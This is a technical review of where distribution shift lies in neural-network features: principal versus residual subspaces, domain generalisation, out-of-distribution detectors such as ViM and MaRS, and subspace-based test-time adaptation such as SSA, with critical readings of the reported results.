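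This is good evidence that class information is concentrated in the top components. The means of the seven classes span at most six dimensions, which one would expect to find among the leading components of a fine-tuned classifier. The evidence about domains is weaker. Even the windows furthest apart share 224 of their 256 components, so the test shows only that domain prediction does not need the first 32, not that those 32 contain no domain information. Dropping them may help simply because large, irrelevant variation makes the small network harder to train. The test also does not cover the supposed noise, since the last window ends at component 288 of 2,048.

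The effect on accuracy was small. Averaged over four benchmarks, the method reached 69.4% on unseen domains with PCA and 68.5% when it clustered the full features, compared with 68.0% for ordinary training. The gain from PCA was 2.0 points on PACS but slightly negative on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects. In the main experiments, the averages carry uncertainties of up to 0.9 points, so a difference of 0.9 is weak evidence. The PCA version dropped both the first 8 components and everything after the 1,032nd, so this comparison can't separate their effects. In a separate test on PACS, accuracy for every window width was highest when the window of retained components started somewhere between components 8 and 128, which favours dropping the top components.

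### Large shifts can be hard to see

The two sets of results are compatible, because shift energy and the ease of recognising a domain are different quantities. Suppose two equally common domains have normally distributed features with the same variance λ_k along direction k, and their means differ by δ_k. The best rule for telling them apart from that one coordinate puts a threshold halfway between the means. It is correct with probability

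Φ(|δ_k| / (2√λ_k))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Accuracy therefore depends on the standardised shift and not on the shift energy.

A leading component might have variance 100 and shift by 3 between domains, while a later one has variance 0.25 and shifts by 1. The leading component has 90% of their combined shift energy, but it shifts by only 0.3 standard deviations and identifies the domain correctly 56% of the time. The later component shifts by 2 standard deviations and is correct 84% of the time. A study that measured energy would therefore find the shift mostly in the leading component, while one that predicted domain labels would find the domain encoded more clearly in the later one.

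Classifiers are especially likely to produce this pattern. The leading components of their features have high variance because the classes differ along them, and these differences are noise when the task is to recognise the domain.

The principal components also depend on the data used for PCA. Zelezetsky and colleagues computed theirs from one fixed appearance, whereas Thomas and colleagues pooled several domains. Pooling adds the differences between domain means to the variance. With two domains of equal size, the variance along direction k grows by δ_k²/4, so a direction with a large enough shift moves towards the top of the spectrum. In the example, the variance of the later component only rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

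### Finding the changing directions from labelled domains

Researchers with labelled data from several domains can estimate the directions in which features shift without assuming where those directions lie in the spectrum. The simplest approach is to compare the mean features of one class across domains. Fixing the class removes the differences between classes that hide the shift. It also ensures that a change in class frequencies isn't mistaken for a change in the features.

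Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, prove when this works. They assume two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and a feature vector that mixes two kinds of hidden variable:

z = Ac + Bs

The invariant variables c have mean yμ_c in every domain. The d_s spurious variables s have mean yμ_e, which differs from one domain e to the next. The matrix [A B] is invertible, so the mixing loses no information. In domain e, the mean feature vector of the class y = 1 is

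m_e = Aμ_c + Bμ_e

The invariant part cancels when one domain's mean is subtracted from another's:

m_e − m_e′ = B(μ_e − μ_e′)

All differences between the domains' means therefore lie in the d_s-dimensional column space of B. With E domains, these differences span at most E − 1 dimensions. They span the whole column space if E is at least d_s + 1 and the domains differ in sufficiently varied ways.

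PCA on the E class means then gives exactly d_s positive eigenvalues, and the rest are zero. Any direction u with eigenvalue zero is perpendicular to every column of B, so u·z = u·Ac depends only on the invariant variables. The method keeps these directions and trains a new linear head on them. It discards the directions with the largest eigenvalues, which PCA is usually used to keep, but here the eigenvalues measure variation between domain means rather than between individual inputs.

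Suppose there are three feature dimensions, two of them spurious. The class means of three domains define a plane, and the direction perpendicular to it is invariant. Two domains define only a line, so one spurious direction also has eigenvalue zero, and nothing in the means distinguishes it from the invariant one.

This failure appeared in synthetic tests with five invariant and five spurious variables. On the tests closest to the assumed model, the method matched the best possible classifier only when it had more than five training domains.

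Wang and colleagues also give a version that compares covariances. If the spurious variables have variance σ₁² in one domain and σ₂² in another, the difference between the class covariances is

(σ₁² − σ₂²) BBᵀ

Two domains are then enough to find the whole spurious subspace, however many dimensions it has. This version fails when the two variances are equal, because their difference is zero. The variances are equal in one of the standard synthetic tests. After Wang and colleagues changed that test so that the variances differed, two domains were enough.

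They then applied both versions to features from trained networks, where the linear model is at best an approximation. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and most training images show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. They treated the two backgrounds as domains. The version based on means raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 62.9% to 76.1%, and the version based on covariances raised it to 82.5%. For a classifier of hair colour that did badly on blond men, the means version raised accuracy on the worst group from 46.4% to 55.4%. The covariance version raised it to 79.7% but lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1%.

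With two domains, the means of one class differ along only one direction, so the first version learned about a single changing direction and still gained 13 points on Waterbirds. Part of the gain might come from retraining the head, but on CLIP features, Wang and colleagues' method reached a worst-case accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 53.0% for an ordinary newly trained linear head. These results connect changing directions to lost accuracy, which shares of shift energy do not. The method made almost no difference when the original network had already been trained to do well on its worst group.

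The number of domains is the main practical limit. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) lowers the number required from d_s + 1 to d_s/k + 1, rounded up, where d_s is the number of spurious dimensions and k is the number of classes. It does this by using the means of all k classes, which can shift in different directions across domains. In PACS, with three training domains and seven classes, the means could identify at most 14 changing directions. If the spurious variables span more than 14 dimensions, some will stay in the subspace that the method treats as invariant.

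### Directions that rank high in every domain

Another approach is to look for directions that remain important in every domain. In common principal component analysis, a classical model, all domains share the same principal components but can differ in variance along them. Zelezetsky and colleagues report something close to this for mild changes of appearance. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026) builds the model into a classifier by penalising features whose covariances do not share a basis. With a ResNet-50, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 68.7% to 69.5%. Accuracy rose on three of them but fell from 49.0% to 47.4% on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs. Because the penalty pushes the source domains towards a common basis, these results provide little evidence about whether ordinary networks have one.

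Anchor PCA needs only some agreement between domains. Seiter, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor PCA*, start by finding the first K principal components in each of E domains. Let Π_e be the matrix that projects onto the principal subspace of domain e, and let Π̄ be the average of these matrices. For a direction v of length one,

vᵀΠ̄v = (1/E) Σ_e ‖Π_e v‖²

This score is 1 if v lies in the principal subspace of every domain, and less otherwise. Anchor PCA takes the first K eigenvectors of

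M = C̄ + 2EλΠ̄

where C̄ is the average covariance and λ here is the weight given to agreement between domains. With λ = 0, this is ordinary PCA on the average covariance. As λ grows, the leading directions converge to those that every domain's principal subspace contains, if there are any.

Seiter and colleagues illustrate the difference with three domains in four dimensions and K = 3. Two directions, a and b, are among the top three in every domain, with average variances of 113 and 93.3. In the remaining plane, each domain has one strong direction, which differs from domain to domain. Averaging spreads this variance over both dimensions of the plane, giving them about 131 and 93.6. Ordinary PCA therefore keeps a and the whole plane but narrowly drops b, even though b is in every domain's top three. Anchor PCA keeps a, b and one direction in the plane.

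They also prove that Anchor PCA is optimal in a specific sense. Suppose the covariance of each domain may gain up to 2Eλ of extra variance in every direction of its own principal subspace. For a chosen subspace with projection matrix Π, the average variance left outside it can then grow by at most

2λ Σ_e (K − tr(Π_e Π))

The trace measures how much the chosen subspace overlaps with that of domain e. Adding this term to the variance already left out gives the worst case, and Anchor PCA selects the subspace that minimises it. In the example, 150 units of extra variance raise ordinary PCA's loss from 93 to 243 and Anchor PCA's from 99 to 163.

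The guarantee does not cover shifts in the mean, reductions in variance or rotations of the principal subspaces. Anchor PCA first subtracts each domain's mean, which removes the shift vector. A direction can therefore rank high in every domain even if the mean moves far along it. Anchor PCA would keep that direction, whereas the method based on class means would discard it if the movement occurred within a class.

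Seiter and colleagues tested Anchor PCA on recordings from 16 chemical sensors whose responses drifted over three years. The data consist of 128 measured quantities, not network features. With 20 components fitted to the first six batches, ordinary PCA explained 98.1% of the variance in those batches but only 75.5% in the last four. The version of Anchor PCA that prioritizes agreement explained 92.8% in the first six and 87.3% in the last four. A linear classifier using the components from this version identified the gas correctly 75.6% of the time on the later batches, compared with 68.6% for ordinary PCA.

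Anchor PCA's advantage depends on future data resembling what the source domains have in common. When fitted to the first eight batches, it explained only 68.1% of the variance in the ninth, against 94.8% for ordinary PCA. It missed much of the ninth batch's first principal component, which ordinary PCA captured almost completely. On the tenth batch Anchor PCA was ahead again, at 95.9% to 92.7%.

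## Shifts that leave the principal subspace

The strongest evidence that new data can move features out of the principal subspace comes from out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data, often images of classes the network never learned. Many of these detectors measure how far a feature vector extends into the residual subspace, where the training features vary very little. This score often works well, and it would be useless if unfamiliar inputs changed the features only inside the principal subspace.

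### The residual score

The usual reference point is Virtual-logit Matching, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, built for classifiers that are already trained. It works in four steps:

1. Move the origin of feature space to a point that lets the head do without its constants b.
2. Measure the training features from this origin and take the K leading eigenvectors of their uncentred second-moment matrix as the principal subspace.
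3. For a new input, compute the length ‖r‖ of the part of its feature vector outside that subspace.
4. Multiply ‖r‖ by a constant α, add the result to the class scores as the score of an extra "none of these" class, and convert all the scores to probabilities.

The constant α is the average highest class score on training images divided by their average residual length, which puts the extra score on the same scale as the real ones. Ranking inputs by the probability of the extra class is the same as ranking them by

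α‖r‖ − log Σ_c exp(ℓ_c)

where ℓ_c is the score of class c. The logarithm, known as the energy score, is high when the network strongly favours some class. An input therefore looks unfamiliar if its residual is long or its class scores are low.

Wang and colleagues set K, the dimension of the principal subspace, to 1,000 for layers with more than 1,500 units and to 512 for narrower ones. This is far more than the first few dozen directions. In a layer of 2,048 units, the residual subspace is the last 1,048 directions, so a long residual means that the features have a large component outside a subspace with about half the layer's dimensions.

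The table shows AUROCs for BiT, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet. An AUROC is the probability (in percent) that a random unfamiliar image is rated more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50.

| Unfamiliar images | Mean residual length | Energy alone | Residual length alone | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 8.16 | 81.1 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 63.6 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
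| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 84.8 | 80.6 | 91.5 |
| iNaturalist (species) | 4.65 | 84.5 | 76.8 | 89.3 |

Residual length is excellent on textures but mediocre on species photographs, where the class scores alone do better. Its accuracy rises with the mean residual length across all four rows. The gap on ImageNet-O arises partly because its creators selected images that fool existing detectors. In a vision transformer pretrained on a larger set of classes, residual length averaged 92.9 over the four datasets, energy 94.9, and ViM 96.2.

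### Weighting residual directions by their variance

The plain residual length treats every residual direction alike, although the training features vary more along some than along others. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, correct for this. They train a small autoencoder to reconstruct the features of familiar images and take the reconstruction error r as the residual. If λᵢ is the variance of familiar residuals along their i-th principal component uᵢ, the score is

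Σᵢ (uᵢ·r)² / λᵢ

This is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures the deviation along each direction relative to the spread of the familiar data in that direction. The same deviation adds a hundred times as much to the squared distance along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

They examined the residuals on MIDOG, a collection of tumour-cell images, and used breast cytology images from an unrelated application as the unfamiliar data. Fewer than a third of the components held more than 90% of the variance in the familiar images' residuals. For each component, they divided the mean squared deviation of the unfamiliar images by that of the familiar ones. The average ratio was 1.64 times larger in the low-variance components than in those holding the first 90% of the variance.

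Di Salvo and colleagues conclude that the deviations of unfamiliar images concentrate in the low-variance directions, but this is true only relative to how much familiar images vary in those directions. If the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar squared deviation is uniform within each group of components, about 85% of the squared deviation of unfamiliar images is still in the high-variance components. The low-variance components hold the other 15%, up from 10% for familiar images. The figure also comes from a single pair of datasets, which are so easy to tell apart that the length of a PCA residual separates them perfectly. All of these components are computed from an autoencoder's reconstruction error, so even the high-variance ones are not the principal components of the features.

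The detection results are more informative because two of the tests keep the task the same and change the setting. Di Salvo and colleagues took the features from a general-purpose vision transformer, which they left unchanged.

| Change from the familiar images | PCA residual length | MaRS | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells, new imaging devices | 92.1 | 93.4 | 45.8 |
| Tumour cells, other cancers and species | 82.9 | 83.4 | 47.0 |
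| Chest X-rays of children instead of adults | 92.9 | 94.0 | 59.3 |
| Skin lesions of new types | 57.3 | 59.2 | 58.4 |

Residual scores easily detect new devices and younger patients but barely detect new types of skin lesion. The use of new classes in detection benchmarks therefore cannot fully explain the success of these scores. The comparison is limited, however, because the skin detectors had only 1,535 familiar images to learn from.

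The ViM column suggests that combining scores can hurt detection. On tumour cells from new devices, the PCA residual reaches 92, but ViM, which combines a residual with the class scores, does worse than chance. The class scores probably outweighed a good residual signal, since the other two detectors that rely on them did just as badly, at 46 and 47.

### Scores that use both subspaces

Other recent detectors treat the principal and residual parts separately before combining them. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a nearest-neighbour detector, which flags an input if its feature vector is far from those of the training images. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, they report 490 times as much variance in the principal subspace as in the residual one, so the residual part has little effect on ordinary distances. Their method, D-KNN, computes one distance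 in each subspace, divides each by its standard deviation on the training images and averages the two.

On CIFAR-100 with a wide ResNet, this raised the average AUROC from 91.5 to 93.7. The largest gain was on handwritten digits. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the share of digits wrongly accepted as familiar fell from 31.3% to 2.3%. But the energy score accepted only 0.01% of the same digits, so the weakness was in the nearest-neighbour distance rather than in detection generally. On ImageNet, the average AUROC rose from 83.9 to 85.2, although it fell from 84.0 to 79.1 on ImageNet-O.

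Peng and colleagues also prove that the risk of detection errors vanishes as the spread of familiar inputs in the residual subspace goes to zero. The result depends mostly on the assumption that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar distances stays fixed as the spread shrinks. Dividing a score by a constant doesn't change how it ranks inputs, so the calibration only gives the residual more weight in the average. The constant comes from training images, whose features collapse more than those of unseen images, so the extra weight also makes ordinary new images look more suspicious.

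ViM does badly in Peng and colleagues' CIFAR-100 comparison, with an average AUROC of 67.6 in the wide ResNet and 62.8 in a ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 figure is hard to trust as a measure of the method, because published results differ widely. For images of house numbers shown to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, Peng and colleagues report 62.1 for ViM, while *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) reports 84.8. The trained networks may differ, and so may the value of K. ViM's default K of 512 would leave no residual directions in a layer of 512 units, so anyone applying it there has to choose another value.

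Yang and colleagues use "residual" differently, to mean the part of a feature vector perpendicular to the predicted class's weight vector. Their detector, CORE, checks whether this part points in the usual direction for that class. This check alone averaged 81.3 over five combinations of network and training set, compared with 80.6 for the energy score and 84.9 for the two together.

CORE describes the part of a feature perpendicular to a class's weight vector as what the classifier discards, but the scores of all the other classes depend on this part. In a fully collapsed network with 100 classes, the cosine between any two weight vectors is −1/99, so the other classes' weight vectors lie almost entirely in the perpendicular part. Because this part contains most of the principal subspace, CORE's results are not evidence about low-variance directions.

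A similar caution applies to the method in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It scores a feature vector by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, using the within-class covariance Σ. For each input, it first subtracts f fᵀ from Σ, where f is the residual part of that input's feature vector. The stated aim is to shrink the covariance along f and so make the distance more sensitive in that direction.

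The algebra suggests the opposite effect. Let a be the class mean minus the principal part of the feature vector, and define

p = fᵀΣ⁻¹f, q = aᵀΣ⁻¹a, s = fᵀΣ⁻¹a

The ordinary squared distance is p − 2s + q. After the subtraction it becomes

q − 1 − (s − 1)²/(p − 1)

Guo and colleagues report that p is far above 1 in practice. The subtraction then removes too much variance along f and leaves it negative. Suppose the residual part is 10 standard deviations long, the other part is 3, and s is zero. The ordinary squared distance is 109, but the adjusted squared distance is 7.99, slightly less than the 9 from the other part alone. Doubling the residual would barely change the adjusted distance, so the method nearly cancels the residual's length instead of amplifying it.

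The method still works, with an average AUROC of 87.4 on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, compared with 83.9 for ViM and 82.5 for the Mahalanobis distance on normalised features. The residual may contribute indirectly, because Guo and colleagues first scale every feature vector to length one. A long residual then leaves a shorter principal part, which is further from the class means. They show that unfamiliar images tend to have longer residuals after this scaling, in both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

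*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 22 scores. In fine-tuned vision transformers, residual and reconstruction scores were among the best at detecting unfamiliar data at every level of difficulty. In convolutional networks, scores based on class margins or on distances to class means and decision boundaries were usually better. Projecting the convolutional networks' features onto the principal subspace before scoring often helped. It improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, so the residual usually added more noise than useful signal for that detector.

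Newer methods train the network to make residuals informative. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fits one subspace to familiar data and another to example outliers, then compares the reconstruction errors. Because this method adjusts the network itself, its results don't show where shifts fall in ordinary networks.

### Why a small residual shift is easy to detect

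Detection, like telling two domains apart, depends on the standardised shift rather than the shift energy. These results can therefore be consistent with the reinforcement learning experiments, where video backgrounds left 94–98% of the shift energy in ten components. In the four-dimensional example, the standardised shifts are 0.71, 0.41, 0.16 and 0.95, so the shift is easiest to detect along v₄, which has only 2% of the shift energy. If the features are normally distributed and the detector is given the sign of the shift, the AUROC from one coordinate is Φ(standardised shift / √2), which gives 69%, 61%, 54% and 75% for the four directions.

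A real residual subspace has hundreds of directions, and small deviations along them add up. Suppose the features are Gaussian, the residual subspace has 1,000 directions and 5% of the variance, and the new domain shifts the features by a third of a standard deviation along each of them. Any one direction would barely separate the two domains, but the sum of squared standardised deviations over all 1,000 would give an AUROC of about 95, without requiring knowledge of the shift's direction. The shift energy in the residual subspace would be one ninth of its variance, or about 0.6% of the total feature variance. If the features also shifted within the principal subspace with twenty times that energy, about 95% of the total shift energy would lie in the principal subspace.

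A residual score also responds to changes in spread. If the target features spread out more in the residual directions while keeping the same mean, the shift vector is zero, but the residuals still get longer.

### Detection without loss of performance

Whether a residual shift does any harm depends on the head. BiT has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so the head's null space, the directions of feature space that don't affect any class score, has at least 1,048 dimensions. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier detector, NuSA, which uses the share of a feature vector's length that lies outside this null space. It detected textures with an AUROC of 95.5, compared with 81.1 for the energy score. Much of what distinguishes textures from familiar images thus appears to lie in directions that have no effect on the output.

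One cited experiment altered images drastically while confining the change in their features to the null space. The change was detectable, and the images no longer resembled anything in the training set, but the network kept its confident predictions.

That explanation cannot cover every network. The head of a vision transformer with 768 features and 1,000 classes may have no null space, in which case any residual shift changes some class scores. The change is small if the head has little weight in the residual directions, but these detection studies do not establish whether it does.

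When an input belongs to a class the network has no label for, such as "textured wall", the network misclassifies it wherever its feature vector lands. The error comes from the missing label, not from movement of the feature vector in a particular direction, so detection benchmarks with new classes provide little evidence about which shifts cause errors on the old classes.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested how well different scores pick out the ordinary test images that a network misclassifies, a task closer to performance loss. Simple scores based on the output probabilities were best in both convolutional networks and transformers. Residual scores were more competitive at detecting unfamiliar data, mainly in transformers. This suggests that unfamiliarity and error affect a network's features and outputs differently, although the test images came from the source distribution and errors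 under a shift might behave differently.

### A decision rule that depends on leakage

The same shift can also harm one decision rule but not another. In *Subspace Representations for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer in 3-D Surface Inspection*, Chowdhury, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find dents in simulated surfaces, then applied them to scans of real objects. One of their classifiers fits a separate principal subspace to the features of each class, normal and dented, and assigns each new feature vector to the class whose subspace is nearer.

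Let P_n and P_d be the matrices that project onto the two subspaces. The distance from a feature vector z to the normal subspace is

e_n(z) = ‖(I − P_n)(z − μ_n)‖

and e_d is defined likewise for the dented class. The classifier's margin is e_n − e_d. If a shift δ moves z, the triangle inequality limits the change in e_n to ‖(I − P_n)δ‖, and the same holds for e_d. So

|change in margin| ≤ ‖(I − P_n)δ‖ + ‖(I − P_d)δ‖

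Chowdhury and colleagues define leakage as the right-hand side divided by the margin's standard deviation on source data. A shift inside both class subspaces has zero leakage and cannot change the margin. Such a shift can still change the output of a linear head, which moves by w·δ wherever δ lies.

In DentNet, a convolutional network with 1,024 features, the normal subspace contained 85% of the shift energy and the dented subspace 98%. Length scales with the square root of energy, so the parts outside these subspaces still have 39% and 14% of the shift's length, respectively. This leakage allowed the margin to move by up to 10.2 standard deviations, and the margin actually moved by 4.8. The output of a linear logistic classifier moved by 14.9 on the same features.

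They then estimated the leakage from ten defect-free real scans of each object type and compared it with the movement on other defect-free scans. The movement stayed below the leakage in all 100 combinations of network, object type and scale, with a median of 0.38 times the limit. This result is stronger than the inequality alone, which assumes that every feature vector moves by the same known amount.

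However, low leakage relative to the shift does not guarantee stability. On DentNet, the scores of a classifier that picks the nearest class mean moved by 3.1 standard deviations, less than those of the nearest-subspace rule, even though it uses no subspace. With two other networks, more of the shift lay outside the normal subspace, and the scores of the nearest-subspace rule moved the most of the three classifiers. On DentNet, the nearest-subspace scores moved less than the logistic scores, but this did not improve the ranking of defects. Both classifiers had an AUROC of 83.7, though at their original thresholds they wrongly flagged 72% and 99% of the defect-free image windows, respectively.

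The inequality also applies to residual detectors. A shift can change the length of a residual by at most the length of the shift's component outside the principal subspace. Residual detectors therefore cannot detect a shift that lies entirely inside the subspace, however much that shift changes the output of a linear head, so low residual scores on a new domain don't guarantee that the network still works there.

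### Separating the explanations

A residual shift could cause errors, be a harmless by-product of whatever does cause them, or be a sign of a change that causes no errors. To tell these apart, researchers need labeled examples of the old classes in a new setting and a way to change one part of the features at a time.

CIFAR-100-C would suit this well because it pairs each clean CIFAR-100 test image with versions corrupted by noise, blur and other effects. Peng and colleagues used some of these images to test detection. Adding the residual distance raised the average AUROC only from 86.4 to 87.7, and the AUROC for Gaussian noise from 93.4 to 94.9. They did not report how much each corruption reduced the classifier's accuracy.

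The missing test would split the feature vectors of each pair of clean and corrupted images into principal and residual parts, then swap the residuals. One hybrid would have the corrupted principal part and the clean residual, and the other the reverse. The unchanged head's accuracy on each hybrid could then be compared with its accuracy on the clean and corrupted images. If restoring the clean residual made the corruption much harder to detect but recovered no accuracy, the residual shift would be a sign of the corruption but not a cause of the errors. If it recovered most of the lost accuracy, the shift in low-variance directions would be causing most of the added errors.

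Researchers should repeat the swap for several values of K, because a residual subspace that starts at the 11th component is very different from one that starts at the 1,001st. They should also test both hybrids, because the predicted class depends on which score is highest, and the two parts together can cause errors that neither causes alone. The experiment requires only stored feature vectors and the last layer's weights, with no retraining.

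## Adapting a model inside the subspace

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model with unlabelled target data while the model is in use. Several recent methods align target features with source features in the principal subspace of the source features. Most of them use the subspace only to measure the mismatch, but their adjustments change the whole feature vector, so an improvement may come from any part of it. Even if such a method recovers most of the accuracy lost to a change of domain, the loss may not have arisen in the subspace.

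### Why matching every unit can fail

Many adaptation methods for classifiers make the predictions on target data more confident. A regression network outputs a single number with no measure of confidence, so Adachi and colleagues used feature alignment instead. The simplest version stores the mean and variance of each unit on source data, then adjusts the feature extractor until the target features match them.

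Their measure of mismatch is the symmetric KL divergence between two normal distributions. For a unit with source variance s², target variance t² and a difference m between the two means, it is

½[(m² + s²)/t² + (m² + t²)/s² − 2]

The divergence divides by both variances. If a unit's mean moves by 0.1 and both variances are 1, the divergence is 0.01. If both variances are a millionth, the same movement gives 10,000, and this unit outweighs everything else in the loss. A unit that was inactive on all the source data has s² = 0, so any activity on target data makes the divergence infinite.

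When Adachi and colleagues aligned every unit, the loss diverged on SVHN and California Housing. On Biwi Kinect, about two thirds of the units have no variance, yet the loss did not diverge and the predictions improved. The outcome therefore probably also depends on how the software handles zeros.

Redundant units cause a separate problem. Suppose two units each have variance 1 on source data and a correlation of 0.99. The source variance is only 0.01 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. If the correlation drops to zero on target data but each unit keeps its mean and variance, the unit-by-unit divergence is zero. Yet the output of a head that subtracts one unit from the other now has ten times the standard deviation it had on source data. The divergence measured along the two principal components is about 49, nearly all of it from the low-variance component.

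### Significant-Subspace Alignment

Adachi and colleagues' method, Significant-Subspace Alignment (SSA), replaces units with principal components:

1. After training, run PCA on the source features. Store the mean, the first K components v_k and their eigenvalues λ_k. The method no longer needs the source data.
2. For each batch of 64 target inputs, subtract the source mean from the feature vectors and project them onto the K components.
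3. Compute the batch's mean m_k and variance t_k² along each component.
4. Compute the loss, which is the divergence above with a weight for each component:

   ½ Σ_k (1 + |w·v_k|) [(m_k² + λ_k)/t_k² + (m_k² + t_k²)/λ_k − 2]

5. Take a gradient step that reduces the loss, changing only the scale and offset parameters of the normalisation layers.

A normalisation layer standardises activations, then multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Adaptation updates these scales and offsets, which are few compared with the other weights, and keeps the head and all other weights fixed. The factor 1 + |w·v_k| gives more weight to components that affect the output.

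The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean label, and negative for anything worse. BN-adapt is a simpler method that updates only the means and variances stored in the batch normalisation layers. The oracle is a network fine-tuned on target labels.

| Change of domain | Unadapted | BN-adapt | SSA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN to MNIST | 0.406 | 0.396 | 0.511 | 0.874 |
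| Biwi Kinect, between men and women | 0.706 | 0.746 | 0.778 | 0.915 |
| California Housing, inland to coastal | 0.605 | 0.318 | 0.639 | 0.729 |
| UTKFace, clean to corrupted | −0.676 | 0.650 | 0.721 | 0.752 |

The faces row comes from a test in which the network made predictions on each batch while still adapting. In the main experiment, which adapts to all the target data before predicting, SSA reached 0.731. Two of the paper's tables give the unadapted score for that experiment as 0.020, but the scores for the 13 types of corruption average −0.678, so 0.020 must be wrong. Low contrast and three kinds of noise have scores between −2.5 and −3.9, which pull even the correct average well below the typical score. The median score across corruptions rose from 0.07 to 0.80 after adaptation.

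SSA closes 22% of the gap to the oracle on MNIST, 34% on Biwi Kinect, 27% on California Housing and 98% on corrupted faces. BN-adapt closes 93% of the gap on corrupted faces without using principal components, so SSA's result there does not prove that almost all the damage from corruption lies in the subspace. The results on MNIST and California Housing are better evidence for the subspace loss, because BN-adapt made the predictions worse on both.

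The rest of the gap is also hard to interpret. It could come from shifts outside the subspace, but it could also come from the oracle's labels, which SSA does not have. Labels would help whether the damage was inside or outside the subspace.

### What makes the subspace loss work

Adachi and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without PCA, they aligned the 100 units with the largest variances.

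| Version | SVHN to MNIST | UTKFace | Biwi Kinect | California Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual units | 0.333 | 0.642 | 0.672 | 0.626 |
| Principal components, equal weights | 0.508 | 0.728 | 0.778 | 0.633 |
| Principal components, weighted by the head | 0.511 | 0.731 | 0.778 | 0.639 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from aligning components instead of units. On SVHN and Biwi Kinect, aligning units was worse than not adapting. Inactive units can't explain this on SVHN, because 353 units are active and the version that aligned units used only 100.

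In a further experiment that supports the same point, Adachi and colleagues replaced the divergence with two distances that do not divide by a variance. The squared Wasserstein distance adds the squared difference in means to the squared difference in standard deviations, and the L1 distance adds the absolute differences.

| Distance | SVHN: units | SVHN: components | UTKFace: units | UTKFace: components | Biwi: units | Biwi: components |
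|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.338 | 0.511 | 0.641 | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.778 |
| Wasserstein | 0.342 | 0.425 | 0.646 | 0.628 | 0.676 | 0.738 |
| L1 | 0.347 | 0.472 | 0.645 | 0.687 | 0.684 | 0.768 |

Aligning individual units worked about equally badly with all three distances. Dividing by small variances can make alignment diverge, but that doesn't explain why alignment fails even when it stays stable, so redundancy is a more likely reason.

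With components, the KL divergence was best on all three datasets. In the Wasserstein distance, the part that depends on the means is the shift energy, so components with large shifts dominate that part. The KL divergence uses the standardised shift, so small movements along low-variance components also count. If the damage lay in the few components with the most shift energy, the Wasserstein distance should have done at least as well. Its lower scores are mild evidence that the lower-variance components matter too, though these components may just provide more information for adjusting the normalisation layers.

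SSA's subspace can also be larger than the space the source features occupy. In the ResNet experiments, K was 100, while the source features had ranks of 14 on SVHN, 76 on UTKFace and about 35 on Biwi Kinect. The subspace therefore contained essentially all the source variance, plus dozens of directions with almost none. The loss divides by the tiny eigenvalues of those extra directions, so it strongly penalises target features that move along them. SSA therefore already controls some of the leakage out of the source features' space.

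The vision transformer trained on SVHN is a stricter test of adapting in a small subspace, because its features had rank 503. With the default of 100 components, SSA raised R² on MNIST from 0.658 to 0.741, and the oracle reached 0.960. A method that matches a histogram of every unit reached 0.724. SSA's R² was only 0.017 higher, which is less than its standard deviation across runs (0.03), so restricting adaptation to 100 components had no clear advantage in this network.

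### Adding a residual term

Predictive Spectral Calibration, the method for which Nguyen and colleagues proved their bound on the change in mean output, adds a term for the residual subspace. Let τ be the average source variance per residual direction, ν the same quantity for a target batch, and μ⊥ the batch's mean residual. The new term is

½[(‖μ⊥‖²/(D − K))(1/τ + 1/ν) + τ/ν + ν/τ − 2]

This is the earlier divergence averaged over the D − K residual directions, assuming they all have the same variance. It penalises shifts in the mean of the residuals and changes in their spread.

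SSA matches the variance along each component but ignores any correlations between components in the target features. Nguyen and colleagues also compare variances along the sum and the difference of each pair of components. If the two variances differ, the components are correlated. This gives K² directions in total, or 10,000 for K = 100.

On MNIST, R² was 0.239 without adaptation and 0.452 with SSA. The new method scored 0.473 without its residual term and 0.457 with it. On corrupted faces, SSA scored 0.583, while the new method scored 0.604 without the residual term and 0.619 with it. On average, the residual term hurt performance on MNIST and helped on corrupted faces.

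Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the type of shift. They argue that corruption leaves the content of a face unchanged, so the residual term helps by suppressing noise outside the subspace. The shift from house numbers to handwritten digits is larger and more varied, and constraining the residual leaves the network too little freedom to adapt.

The results for individual corruptions do not fit this explanation well. The residual term lowered R² for seven of the 13, including Gaussian noise and shot noise, where suppressing noise should help most. R² rose by about 0.08 each for snow, brightness and pixelation, and without these three, the residual term would have lowered the average by 0.005.

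Some of the columns may be mislabelled, however. Gaussian noise and shot noise look similar, and their unadapted scores are nearly identical in Adachi and colleagues' experiments (−2.54 and −2.52), whereas Nguyen and colleagues report −2.56 and −0.72. If the labels are wrong, we can't tell which corruptions benefited, but three still gained a lot and most lost a little.

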